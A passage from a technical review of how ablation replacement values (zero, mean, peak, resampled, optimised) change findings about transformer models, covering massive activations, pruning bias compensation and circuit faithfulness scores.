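With half of Mistral's attention neurons ablated, peak and zero differ by about 3 points, while resampling performs more than 20 points worse than any of the constants. In ViT, the differences between peak, mean and zero are not statistically significant.

The second table shows how much the cross-entropy loss rose when half the neurons were ablated.

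| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.69 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.54 | 1.44 | 1.70 |
| Zero | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 1.69 |

In the three language models, peak ablation does 21% to 27% less damage than zero ablation. This difference roughly measures how much it matters that some neurons don't rest at zero, because the two methods differ only for neurons whose estimated peak isn't zero. The true difference could be larger, since errors in estimating the peaks make peak ablation look more damaging than it is.

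The resampling results are weaker evidence about resampling in general because the inputs were so unusual. If all the replacement values come from the same random text, they also consistently represent the wrong input to later layers. The results also vary in ways that are hard to explain, since text generated by OPT was the least harmful source of replacements in OPT at 50% (29.90% accuracy) and the most harmful in Mistral (17.93%).

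### How strong is the evidence for the peak?

Some of the error bars overlap. At 50%, Mistral's three accuracies are clearly separate, but its losses overlap for peak ablation (2.35 ± 0.08) and mean ablation (2.43 ± 0.07). RoBERTa's accuracies overlap for all three methods. The differences between methods may still be more reliable than the overlap suggests, because the same seed presumably selects the same neurons for every method. Pochinkov and colleagues observe that in ViT, nearly all the variation in damage comes from which neurons they ablated. Comparing the methods seed by seed would remove that variation, but the published figures are averages over seeds.

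In OPT and Mistral, when half the neurons are ablated, accuracy varies about ten times as much between seeds with mean or zero ablation as with peak ablation. A few neurons with large offsets could explain this for zero ablation if they cause much of the damage, since each seed selects a different random half of the neurons. However, three seeds give only a crude estimate of spread, and large offsets wouldn't explain why accuracy also varies so much with mean ablation.

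The 90% results deserve little weight. With zero ablation, ViT's accuracy is 0.50%, or five correct images out of 1,000, where random guessing would get one. In RoBERTa, zero beats peak by almost 5 points, but the losses for the three constants are between 12.99 and 13.53, which is worse than the loss of about 10.8 from giving equal probability to each of RoBERTa's roughly 50,000 tokens. Even 50% ablation is far more drastic than removing one head or a handful of neurons, as most ablation experiments do.

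A more basic limitation is that Pochinkov and colleagues compared only three constants: the peak, the mean and zero. These nearly coincide for a neuron with a symmetric distribution around zero. The hypothesis predicts that the loss will rise as the replacement moves away from the resting value in either direction. One could test this by setting a neuron to a series of values on both sides of its peak and seeing where the loss is lowest. In their results, the peak was often slightly better than the other two constants, which is compatible with a minimum at the resting value or elsewhere.

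They also left out MLP neurons, reasoning that an activation function that favours positive values would complicate the analysis. The three constants could easily rank differently for MLP neurons.

### Optimised constants in GPT-2 Small

Li and Janson compared the damage done by the common replacement values with the damage done by the least harmful one. They used indirect object identification, the task from the Bilbo and Frodo example, in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. They ablated GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks one at a time, 156 components in all. They measured the damage, which they call the ablation loss gap, by KL divergence.

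Besides zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation, the experiments included two methods that use contrasting prompts, made by replacing the names in the original prompt with other random names. Counterfactual ablation replaces an activation with its value on the contrasting prompt, which is activation patching. Counterfactual mean ablation uses the average activation over such prompts.

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
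|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as the best constant, resample ablation nearly six times as much, and mean ablation three times as much. Li and Janson proved that the best constant must do the least damage among total ablations, so the experimental finding is the size of the gap.

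Counterfactual ablation does only slightly more damage than optimal ablation for the median component, but more than eight times as much on average. Patching a few components must therefore do far more damage than holding them at a good constant. These components probably carry the names in the sentence. Patching them gives later layers the wrong name, whereas a constant can avoid favoring any name.

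The rank correlations measure how closely each method agrees with counterfactual ablation about which components matter most. Optimal ablation agrees best and zero ablation worst. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best earlier measure of lost information, because the two prompts share most of their tokens and the replacement is less likely to be inconsistent with the rest of the model. But counterfactual ablation is also imperfect, so zero ablation's correlation of 0.590 shows that the two methods rank components differently but doesn't establish which ranking is right.

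For the median component, the optimal constant does three times better than the mean. No constant could do much better than the mean if damage grew with distance from a resting value and that value were close to the mean for nearly all neurons. So either the resting value is often far from the mean in GPT-2, or the least harmful constant depends on something else, such as how later layers respond. Li and Janson did not try peak ablation, so we can't tell from their experiment which explanation is right.

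Differences in method also prevent a direct comparison with the experiment on random neurons. Li and Janson replaced whole components, so each head's constant is a vector with 64 coordinates. They used a separate constant for each token position, up to the length of the shortest prompt, and did not replace the first position. Because their prompts were very uniform, these constants can reflect what is typical of the third or tenth word. Pochinkov and colleagues used a single value per neuron on general text, which can capture much less about the input. Resampling was less damaging in Li and Janson's experiment because the replacements came from other prompts of the same type. On average, it did about as much damage as replacing with zero, rather than several times more.

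### Zero and mean in newer models

Recent studies usually ablate with one value and repeat some of their experiments with another as a check. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) has the most informative comparison because it covers seven model families. For each grammatical phenomenon in BLiMP, it selected the 1% of units (single coordinates of a model's activations) that responded most to it, ablated them, and measured the drop in accuracy. It then correlated the drops from zero ablation with those from mean ablation.

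The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The study links this pattern to the mean activations, which are around 0.0001 or smaller in the models with high correlations but often significantly different from zero in GPT-2.

Li and Janson found zero ablation to be very harmful in GPT-2 Small, but that model may be unusual. GPT-2 adds learned biases in places where newer models often have none, and these biases could give its activations an offset. Zero ablation may therefore be less harmful in current models than their result suggests.

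The comparison has weaknesses, however. A correlation shows that the two methods agree on which phenomena suffer most, but it would still be high if one method did twice as much damage throughout. The study also describes its mean as taken over the activations of all units in all layers. If this was a single pooled number, positive and negative offsets could cancel and leave it close to zero, even if individual units rest far from zero. Mean ablation was also not very selective, lowering accuracy by 7.88% on average when applied to the selected units and by 5.82% when applied to random ones. The means came from the last token of each sentence, so they may have been poor replacements for activations at earlier tokens.

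*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the size of the damage. It ablated the five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The drops below are averaged over four random samples of the test data.

| Replacement | Drop on GSM8K | Drop on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 40.6% ± 6.8 | 60.2% ± 4.3 |
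| Mean | 36.3% ± 5.9 | 55.4% ± 9.4 |

Zero ablation does about a tenth more damage than mean ablation, but the difference is smaller than the variation between samples. Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by only about 6%. If zero ablation did harm mainly by pushing the model into an unfamiliar state, we would expect a larger drop from random heads, unless the five maths heads have unusually large offsets. That exception is unlikely because mean ablation preserves the offset and still does nearly as much damage.

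*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) looks for the attention heads that matter when small Llama models adapt to a new language. It normally replaces a head's output with its mean on the source language. It also repeats the tests with zero, which it calls the harsher intervention, and still finds that the selected heads matter. It warns, however, that setting all the other heads to zero can produce a good score because those heads were interfering. Damage from ablation can therefore overstate or understate a head's importance.

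A replacement that does less damage can also make heads harder to tell apart. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studies attention heads that emerge when developers train a model to reason. In preliminary experiments, the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the study used zero ablation. It interprets a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output, including the constant part.

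That caution is justified, because a clearer contrast between groups isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose two groups of heads carry equally useful information, but one group also supplies a large constant. Zero ablation would separate the groups sharply, while mean ablation would correctly show that their information is equally useful. The difference zero ablation finds is real, because the model relies on the constant, but it has nothing to do with reasoning about the current input.

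### Why zero beat the mean in image networks

In an older paper, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found the opposite. They ablated growing numbers of units in convolutional networks that classified small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each unit was a feature map, a grid of activations that records where in the image a pattern occurs. They set the maps either to zero or to their average over the training set, calculated separately for each point on the grid. Zero did significantly less damage, so they used it in the rest of their experiments.

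These networks applied ReLU in every layer except the output. A ReLU unit that detects a rare pattern outputs exactly zero most of the time, so zero is both its resting value and its most common value. Its mean is slightly positive because it fires on a few inputs. For such a unit, zero ablation is the same as peak ablation, and the result fits the idea that the resting value does the least damage.

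This can be true even though, as derived earlier, the mean gives the lowest squared error when later layers respond linearly. For example, suppose 20 independent ReLU units each take the value 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and a later unit computes ReLU(sum − 1) from their sum. On 82% of inputs, none of the 20 fires and the later unit outputs 0.

Setting all 20 units to zero makes the later unit always output 0, which is correct on those 82% of inputs. The mean of each unit is 0.1, so mean ablation gives a sum of 2 and an output of 1 on every input, which is never correct. The expected squared error is still lower with mean ablation (17.3 against 20.0), because 1 is slightly closer than 0 to the large outputs that occur when a unit fires. But classification accuracy depends on how many inputs the network gets wrong, and mean ablation changes the later unit's output on the 82% of inputs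 where zero ablation preserves it. Mean ablation also puts the network in a state it never encounters in training, with many patterns faintly present at once.

This argument doesn't apply to most transformer neurons. Attention pre-output neurons have no activation function, so zero is not the lower limit of their range. GELU and SiLU neurons can output negative values, and Kong and colleagues showed that later layers use these values by removing them. Among the models above, the MLP neurons of OPT are the closest match to the image networks because they use ReLU, as Pochinkov and Schoots note. Zero should work well for those neurons, but the peak-ablation experiment covered only OPT's attention neurons.

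### Scoring neurons by distance from zero

The method that Pochinkov and Schoots used to remove a skill from a model provides an indirect test of where neurons rest. As explained earlier, two of its importance measures, the average absolute activation and the root mean square, can miss the specialization of a neuron with a large offset, while the standard deviation ignores offsets. The root mean square and the standard deviation are closely related:

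(root mean square)² = (standard deviation)² + (mean)²

For a neuron with a mean of zero, they are identical. If many neurons rested far from zero, the standard deviation should do better.

The researchers judged each measure by the largest difference it could produce between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text. They concluded that the average absolute activation was the most reliable measure across MLP and attention layers together, but this does not rank the measures for attention neurons alone. When they reversed the task, keeping code and removing general ability, some measures did worse than random pruning on attention neurons, and the average absolute activation was again the most consistent overall. The standard deviation had no general advantage, which is mild evidence against large offsets in most neurons.

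It is only mild because the test is not neutral. The method deletes neurons by setting them to zero, and a measure based on distance from zero also reflects how much this deletion changes. For example, the standard deviation of the neuron that rests at 3 and moves a little further on code marks it as a coding neuron, but deleting it would remove a constant of 3 from the model's computation on every text. Its average absolute activation makes it look like a generalist, so the method leaves it alone. Offsets could therefore make the absolute measure perform better by keeping the method from deleting neurons that are dangerous to set to zero.

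Pochinkov and Schoots also tried to compensate for offsets directly. After deleting neurons from OPT 1.3B, they adjusted the output bias by what the neurons would have contributed at their mean activation on the text where they wanted to preserve performance. This is equivalent to mean ablation, and in early tests it did not work well for attention neurons. That result is less surprising given the later experiment on random neurons. With half of the attention neurons in the same model ablated, accuracy was 42.39% with mean ablation and 41.77% with zero ablation, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

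## How much do models depend on activations that hardly change?

Setting a few nearly constant activations to zero makes some language models fail completely, but setting them to their averages lets the models work normally. These activations are extreme cases, so they show how much a constant can matter but not how many neurons have a non-zero resting value. Model compression, which can remove thousands of neurons at once, gives a better idea of the effect of ordinary constants. In one model, adding back the average output of the removed neurons undid about a quarter of the damage.

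### Four activations in LLaMA2-7B

In most texts, LLaMA2-7B has four massive activations, in two residual-stream coordinates at each of two tokens. Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. The two largest average 2,557 and −1,507, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. Across 100 sequences, each of these two had a standard deviation of only 5.5% of its mean.

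Sun and colleagues overwrote these activations in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They did the same in LLaMA2-13B, which has two massive activations, both at the first token. The table shows perplexity on three text datasets and average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
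|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these benchmarks, so the models do no better than chance after zeroing. Both interventions remove all the information that the activations carry about the text, but only zeroing does harm, so the models depend on the activations' constant value and not on that information.

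As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed four activations of about median size. Performance did not drop, so the model doesn't break whenever any four activations are changed. But the control changed each activation by only about 0.2, while zeroing the massive ones changed the largest by more than 2,500, so it doesn't show whether changing other activations by that much would do as much harm.

Mean replacement typically moves the largest activation by over 100, hundreds of times the size of an ordinary activation, yet has almost no effect, so distance alone does not explain the harm. Normalisation is probably the reason. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the massive coordinates at a token keep nearly fixed ratios to one another. When one is 5% above its average, the others are about 5% above theirs, and normalisation divides out the common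 factor.

Zeroing the two large coordinates causes the amplification described earlier, on a much larger scale. They give the residual stream at the first token a length of about 2,970. If the other 4,094 coordinates have a typical size of 0.5, their combined length is about 32. After zeroing, normalisation divides by 32 instead of 2,970, so every other coordinate reaches the next layer about 93 times larger than usual. Attention heads in later layers also lose the fixed vector that marks the token as an attention sink.

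### From neurons to massive activations

A few MLP neurons seem to produce massive activations, which are not MLP or attention pre-output neurons themselves. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the activations in Llama and Qwen models to the MLPs of one or two early layers. When a token's normalised vector lies along a particular direction, these MLPs square its strength along that direction and multiply the result by a large number. MLPs in the last few layers then add values of the opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations before the model makes its prediction.

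*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that a single coordinate of the MLP's input determines whether massive activations appear. When that coordinate is extreme enough, the MLP's output is approximately a mixture of a few neurons' output vectors (columns of the output matrix).

These neurons therefore make a large, nearly constant contribution at the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary in seven models. In each model, over 98% of the tokens produced massive activations when placed at the start of a text, but they rarely did so at later positions. You could easily miss this in a histogram pooled over all positions, because first tokens are a tiny share of the data.

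### Does the result hold in other models?

Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 models and found massive activations in all but one, OLMo-2 7B. They calculated separate means for the first token and for later tokens on one text collection, RedPajama, and used them on the three test collections. The table shows WikiText perplexity for eight of the models, with the beginning-of-sequence token included.

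| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing the activations with their mean did almost no harm in any of the 17 models, which confirms half of the original finding. The other half, that zeroing them severely harms the model, held in only some models. Zeroing raised perplexity to above 6,000 in six models, by a factor of 10 to 25 in three, and by at most 11% in the other eight.

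Without the beginning-of-sequence token, replacing activations with their mean worked slightly less well in some models. In Gemma 3 4B, this raised perplexity from 8.47 to 9.00, whereas replacing them with zero raised it to 267.

Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of whether zeroing massive activations would damage a model. The damage tended, weakly, to be worst in models where these activations appear suddenly, stay constant through the middle layers and vanish suddenly. This may be partly because the experiment overwrites the activations only in the layer where they first appear. In Falcon-2 11B, where they grow in several steps, later layers can still add most of the constant after the intervention. The model's small rise in perplexity, from 4.91 to 5.28, therefore doesn't prove that it could do without the constant.

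### Learned dependence

A transformer doesn't need massive activations to work well, even if one trained with them can't do without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the normalisation. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and the perplexity was 10.1. Adding a normalisation step at the end of each block reduced the largest activation to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8. Replacing normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate reduced it to 153, with a perplexity of 10.0.

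Owen and colleagues got a similar result with a one-billion-parameter model. They combined a bounded function of this kind with a method that limits the variance of the weights. This cut the largest activation from 1,416 to 45, and average benchmark accuracy stayed at 50.3%.

The collapse after zeroing therefore shows that a particular trained model's later layers have adapted to the constant, not that every design would need it. The constant's exact size doesn't seem to matter much. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues switched off weight decay (a training penalty on large weights), the largest activation rose to 12,275 and perplexity worsened slightly, to 10.4.

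Too much constancy may even harm a model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that once a token acquires massive activations, its residual stream keeps almost the same pattern across layers and inputs. An intervention that made this pattern less constant improved performance on several tasks.

### Adding a constant to a sparse model

Massive activations are few and enormous. Compression methods affect far more neurons, most of them with small activations. As described earlier, Xu and colleagues set small activations to zero to make a model faster and then add a learned vector to limit the damage. For a layer with input x and weight matrix W, they compute

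y = W S(x) + Wα

where S sets every coordinate of x below a threshold to zero, and α is the added vector. They train only α, by making the sparse model's predictions match those of the original. The table shows WikiText perplexity without and with the added vector.

| Activations set to zero | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.75 | 5.49 | 8.99 |
| 25% | 6.88 → 6.92 | 5.52 → 5.58 | 9.04 → 8.94 |
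| 50% | 8.34 → 7.83 | 6.00 → 5.86 | 9.75 → 9.26 |
| 60% | 11.62 → 9.63 | 6.90 → 6.51 | 11.38 → 10.42 |

In Llama, the vector removes about a third of the increase in perplexity at 50% sparsity and two fifths at 60%. At 25%, where there is little damage, it makes Llama and Mistral slightly worse. It lowers Qwen's perplexity to just below the original model's, even though training only pushes the sparse model to match the original. These small differences may be due to chance or to using WikiText for both training and testing.

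Some of the gain at 50% depends on that choice of text. When Xu and colleagues trained the vector on C4 instead, perplexity on WikiText was 7.95 for Llama and 5.94 for Mistral, so about three quarters of the gain remained for Llama and less than half for Mistral.

These results are weak evidence about natural resting values, because training chooses α to repair the damage from zeroing. Xu and colleagues derive that in the final layer, the best α makes Wα match the output that zeroing removed as closely as a constant can, with more weight on changes that affect the predictions most. The best α need not reflect any neuron's resting value. For example, suppose a neuron rests at 0 and rises to 0.2 on half of all tokens, and the threshold is 0.3. The method sets all of its activations to zero, and if later computation is linear, the best constant to add back is their original mean, 0.1. In earlier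 layers, α can also compensate for damage elsewhere in the model.

Another experiment shows that the gain depends on how the constant is learned. With half the activations of a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model set to zero, perplexity was 17.03. Learning α reduced it to 15.43, while learning a bias directly gave 17.07. Xu and colleagues conclude that a bias is less expressive. But Wα is the same for every input, so a directly learned bias could have had the same value. The difference must come from how easily training finds a good constant, so the gain doesn't measure how large a natural constant the zeroing removed.

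### Centring activations on their most common value

A different compression method provides more direct evidence, because it uses a value measured in the original model. Chua, Pan and Jain (2024), in *Post-Training Statistical Calibration for Higher Activation Sparsity*, found that the MLP neurons of Falcon-7B, which are ungated and use GELU, have activations that peak away from zero, especially in deeper layers. They subtract the peak value η from every activation in a layer and add its effect to the bias:

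y = W(x − η) + (Wη + b)

They then zero the coordinates of x − η that are close to zero, which amounts to setting activations near the peak to the peak value.

They measured what share of these activations they could set to a constant before average benchmark accuracy fell by 1%. In Falcon-7B, the share rose from 30.5% without centring to 50.3% with it. In MPT-7B, another ungated GELU model, it rose from 12.7% to 57.4%. Replacing many of these activations with the peak therefore does much less harm than replacing them with zero.

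This helps fill the gap left by the peak-ablation experiments of Pochinkov and colleagues, which covered only attention neurons. But it doesn't establish that the peak is better than the mean. Chua and colleagues note that the mean or median can serve as a quick estimate of the peak, and they used the median in one version of the test. They also used a single η for a whole layer, so they didn't estimate individual neurons' resting values. They didn't centre gated MLPs, whose activations already peaked near zero, consistent with the measurements described earlier.

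### Removing neurons but keeping their average

Structured pruning makes a model smaller by deleting whole neurons and attention heads. Deletion alone is zero ablation. *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLAP, which also adds the deleted units' average output to a bias. This turns the deletion into mean ablation. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) uses the same step.

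FLAP scores each unit by multiplying the variance of its activation by the squared length of its output vector, then deletes the units with the lowest scores. Like the standard deviation in the earlier skill-removal experiments, this score ignores a neuron's average activation. FLAP can therefore delete a neuron whose activation always stays near 3 and add its nearly constant output to the bias.

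An and colleagues compared this variance score with one based on activation size, pruning half of LLaMA-7B and adding the bias in every case. When they removed the same share from every layer and module, perplexity was 57.57 with the variance score and 84.79 with the size score. When they used FLAP's own method to divide the cuts between layers, perplexity was 31.80 and 34.09, respectively. This suggests that some units have a substantial average activation but vary little, although the scores also use the weights differently, and the size score did slightly better in one of the four comparisons.

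An and colleagues plot perplexity with and without the bias and report that the benefit grows as they prune more. *TriSP* (Kara laouar, Bouyahiaoui and Boutorh, 2026) gives figures for Vicuna-7B, whose perplexity before pruning is 6.78. With half the model pruned, the bias reduced perplexity from 31.67 to 20.79. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the bias removed 27% of the loss that pruning had added. At two lighter levels of pruning, the bias reduced perplexity from 15.83 to 13.02 and from 10.95 to 9.65, which removed 23% and 26% of the added loss.

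The bias lowers perplexity more as pruning increases, but it removes roughly the same share of the added loss each time, about a quarter. A constant equal to the mean cannot remove the rest.

A quarter is more than one would expect from the earlier experiment on random attention neurons, where replacing half of them with their means instead of zero avoided only about a tenth of the added loss. The choice of units probably explains some of this difference. Pruning methods select units whose removal does little harm, and FLAP favours those that vary little, for which the mean is an especially good replacement. Pruning also removes MLP neurons, which the earlier experiment did not ablate. The gain in Vicuna is therefore not an estimate for a typical neuron.

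The bias is less useful when pruning is light. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025), which mainly tests models with 20% removed, reports that the bias doesn't always improve performance. With heavier pruning, more flexible corrections can do better. At 30%, *COEC* (2026) did better than FLAP's bias on all six models tested. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reached a perplexity of 10.86, compared with 11.89 for the bias. The bias remained competitive at 10% to 20%.

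A bias based on the mean also depends on the dataset used to calculate that mean. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration*, therefore calculated their averages from a mixture of encyclopedia articles, web text, code and mathematics. In Qwen2.5 14B, the mixture barely changed average benchmark accuracy with 25% pruned (53.94%, against 53.96% with a single source), but raised it from 35.9% to 37.35% with 50% pruned.

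Pruning can also make the averages out of date, because removing units from early layers changes the activations of later ones. Wu and colleagues prune in several rounds and remeasure the activations after each round. With half of Qwen2.5 32B pruned, their method averaged 46.65% accuracy, compared with 36.59% for FLAP, which measures activations only once. Remeasuring changes both which units are pruned and the constants that replace them, and Wu and colleagues don't report how much of the improvement comes from each.

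## How can the choice of replacement value change a finding about a model?

The same component can seem to drive a behaviour or seem unrelated to it, depending on the replacement value. Often both results are correct because the ablations test different things. Replacing a component's activation with its average over a task's prompts keeps whatever the component does on every prompt in the task, while replacing it with zero removes that as well.

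### One attention head in Gemma 2 2B

A researcher working in their spare time found a case where zero and mean ablation gave opposite results. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The SAE rewrites each vector as a combination of only 100 features from a dictionary of 16,384.

They then looked for a feature related to induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. After "A B … A", for example, the next token should be B. They wrote 2,000 prompts of this form and chose the feature that responded most strongly to them compared with control prompts. It also responds to repeated words in ordinary text, such as "Never stop. Never break." They then ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time, replacing each head's output with either zero or its mean over the same induction prompts. The table shows how the feature's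 activation changed.

| Head | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

The researcher had written in a draft that head 3 drives the feature, but dropped this conclusion after trying mean ablation. They reasoned that no head ever outputs exactly zero in training, so the model reacts unpredictably to zero, while replacing the head's output with its mean removes only its variation.

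But an unpredictable reaction is unlikely, because only normalisation and one MLP lie between the head and the feature. The mean ablation result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because we should expect small changes whether or not head 3 matters. Suppose the feature's activation averages 10 on the induction prompts, and head 3 contributes 5.7 of this on average. Zero ablation lowers the average by 57%. Mean ablation replaces the head's contribution on every prompt with 5.7, so the average stays at 10. If the feature reads the residual stream linearly, mean ablation of any head leaves the average unchanged, however strongly that head drives the feature.

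This argument assumes that the mean comes from the token position where the researcher measured the feature. Their code inserts the same vector at every position, and they don't say which positions they averaged over. If they averaged over the whole prompt, the mean mostly reflects tokens that aren't repeats. The result would then suggest that head 3 adds roughly the same amount to the feature on all tokens, like a neuron with a non-zero resting activation.

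Replacing head 3's output with its mean over ordinary text would help distinguish these possibilities, which neither of the two original results can do. If the head contributes 5.7 to the feature on all text, the average would stay at 10. If it contributes only 0.5 on ordinary text, the average would fall to 4.8, which would show that the head responds to repetition.

The evidence comes from one layer of one model and from artificial prompts, and the researcher did not try resampling. Zero and mean ablation disagreed with all three SAEs the researcher trained from different random seeds, but the effect sizes come from a single run. The two methods don't always disagree, since ablating head 6 lowered a different feature by about 30% with both.

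*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found the same result with three kinds of replacement value. It studies prompts with examples of addition in which every answer is one too high, so the model has to continue the pattern. Ablating the heads responsible made the model give the ordinary sum 100% of the time, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each prompt. The mean came from 100 ordinary addition problems, so it couldn't preserve the off-by-one signal the way a mean over induction prompts can preserve an induction signal.

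### Circuits in GPT-2 Small

The replacement value matters even more for circuits. A circuit is a small set of components, often with specific connections between them, that researchers believe is enough for a task. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it, which is usually most of the model, and check whether the model can still do the task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation for this and defines a circuit's faithfulness as

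(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, C is the model with only the circuit intact, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. The replacement value affects both m(C) and m(∅). When the whole model gets 90% of answers right and the circuit gets 60%, faithfulness is 0.67 if the fully ablated model gets 0%, but 0.47 if it gets 33%.

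Li and Janson searched for the best circuits in GPT-2 Small under four replacement methods. On the task from the Bilbo and Frodo example, they compared circuits that keep 1,000 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resample ablation. A circuit of this size therefore seems to leave over eight times as much unexplained when the other connections carry resampled values as when they carry optimised constants. Li and Janson did not test circuits under zero ablation.

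The choice of method also changes how circuits that earlier researchers worked out by hand compare with the alternatives. Under the three older methods, Li and Janson found circuits with fewer connections than one of these manual circuits and 84% to 85% lower loss, which suggests that the manual circuit was far from the best available. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. On the date-completion task, the reductions were 70% to 84% under the older methods and 42% under optimal ablation.

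Li and Janson infer that spoofing inflates the loss under the older methods, since the careful manual work probably did find the important components. They assume that the hand-made circuits are good, although ablation is used partly to test such circuits. The optimised constants may also carry some information about the task, as discussed earlier.

The choice of replacement value can also change where a model seems to recall facts. Li and Janson gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and corrupted the tokens that name the subject. They then restored the original output of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token and measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability came back.

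When they corrupted the subject with random noise, the usual method, no group of layers recovered more than 20.2%. When they used an optimised constant instead, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise. The noise results suggest that many layers each contribute a little, whereas the constant's results suggest that a few layers account for most of the effect. The higher peak is partly a product of the method, because they trained a separate constant for each group to maximise its recovery, but that training can't explain why other groups recovered less than with noise.

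### How faithfulness scores shift

In the studies that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reviewed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, researchers had tested circuits in seven different ways, one for each study. Their main example was the hand-made circuit for the Bilbo and Frodo task. Its discoverers reported that it recovers 87% of the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. They had replaced heads outside the circuit with their mean outputs on prompts with random names. Miller and colleagues found that several changes to this procedure alter the score:

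- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it to nearly 150%, as they report in a post about the paper.
- Resampling from individual prompts generally gave lower scores than using the mean, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads.
- Ablating at all token positions, rather than only at those outside the circuit's specified positions, lowered it.
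- Averaging over more prompts raised it. They needed only about four prompts to reproduce the original 87%, perhaps because a mean over so few prompts still favours particular wrong names.

A score above 100% means that the circuit produces a larger logit difference between the two names than the whole model does. For example, if three parts of a model contribute 5, −3 and −1 to the logit difference, the whole model's difference is 1, and a circuit containing only the first part scores 500%. Such a circuit performs the task but omits the parts that reduce the logit difference.

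The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the whole model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The original calculation divided the circuit's average by the model's average, which here would give 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 138%. Scores on individual prompts varied enormously, with some above 10,000%, so an average close to 100% can hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves very differently from the model.

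The clearest example is a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduced accuracy to about 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling the whole model reduced it to 0%, and the circuit also scored 0% with resampling. The replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they supplied a wrong answer instead of no answer. The circuit's score therefore doesn't show that it lacks information about the right sport. The researchers who found the circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the result doesn't refute their claim.

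Mean ablation is sometimes the harsher test. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits by giving excluded connections their values from a contrasting prompt. Among circuits that complete descriptions of Python functions, switching the replacement to the mean reduced the score to 0.00 for one in Gemma 3 1B and one in Llama 3.2 3B, while one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the replacement value grows with the number of ablated connections.

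### What each replacement asks of a circuit
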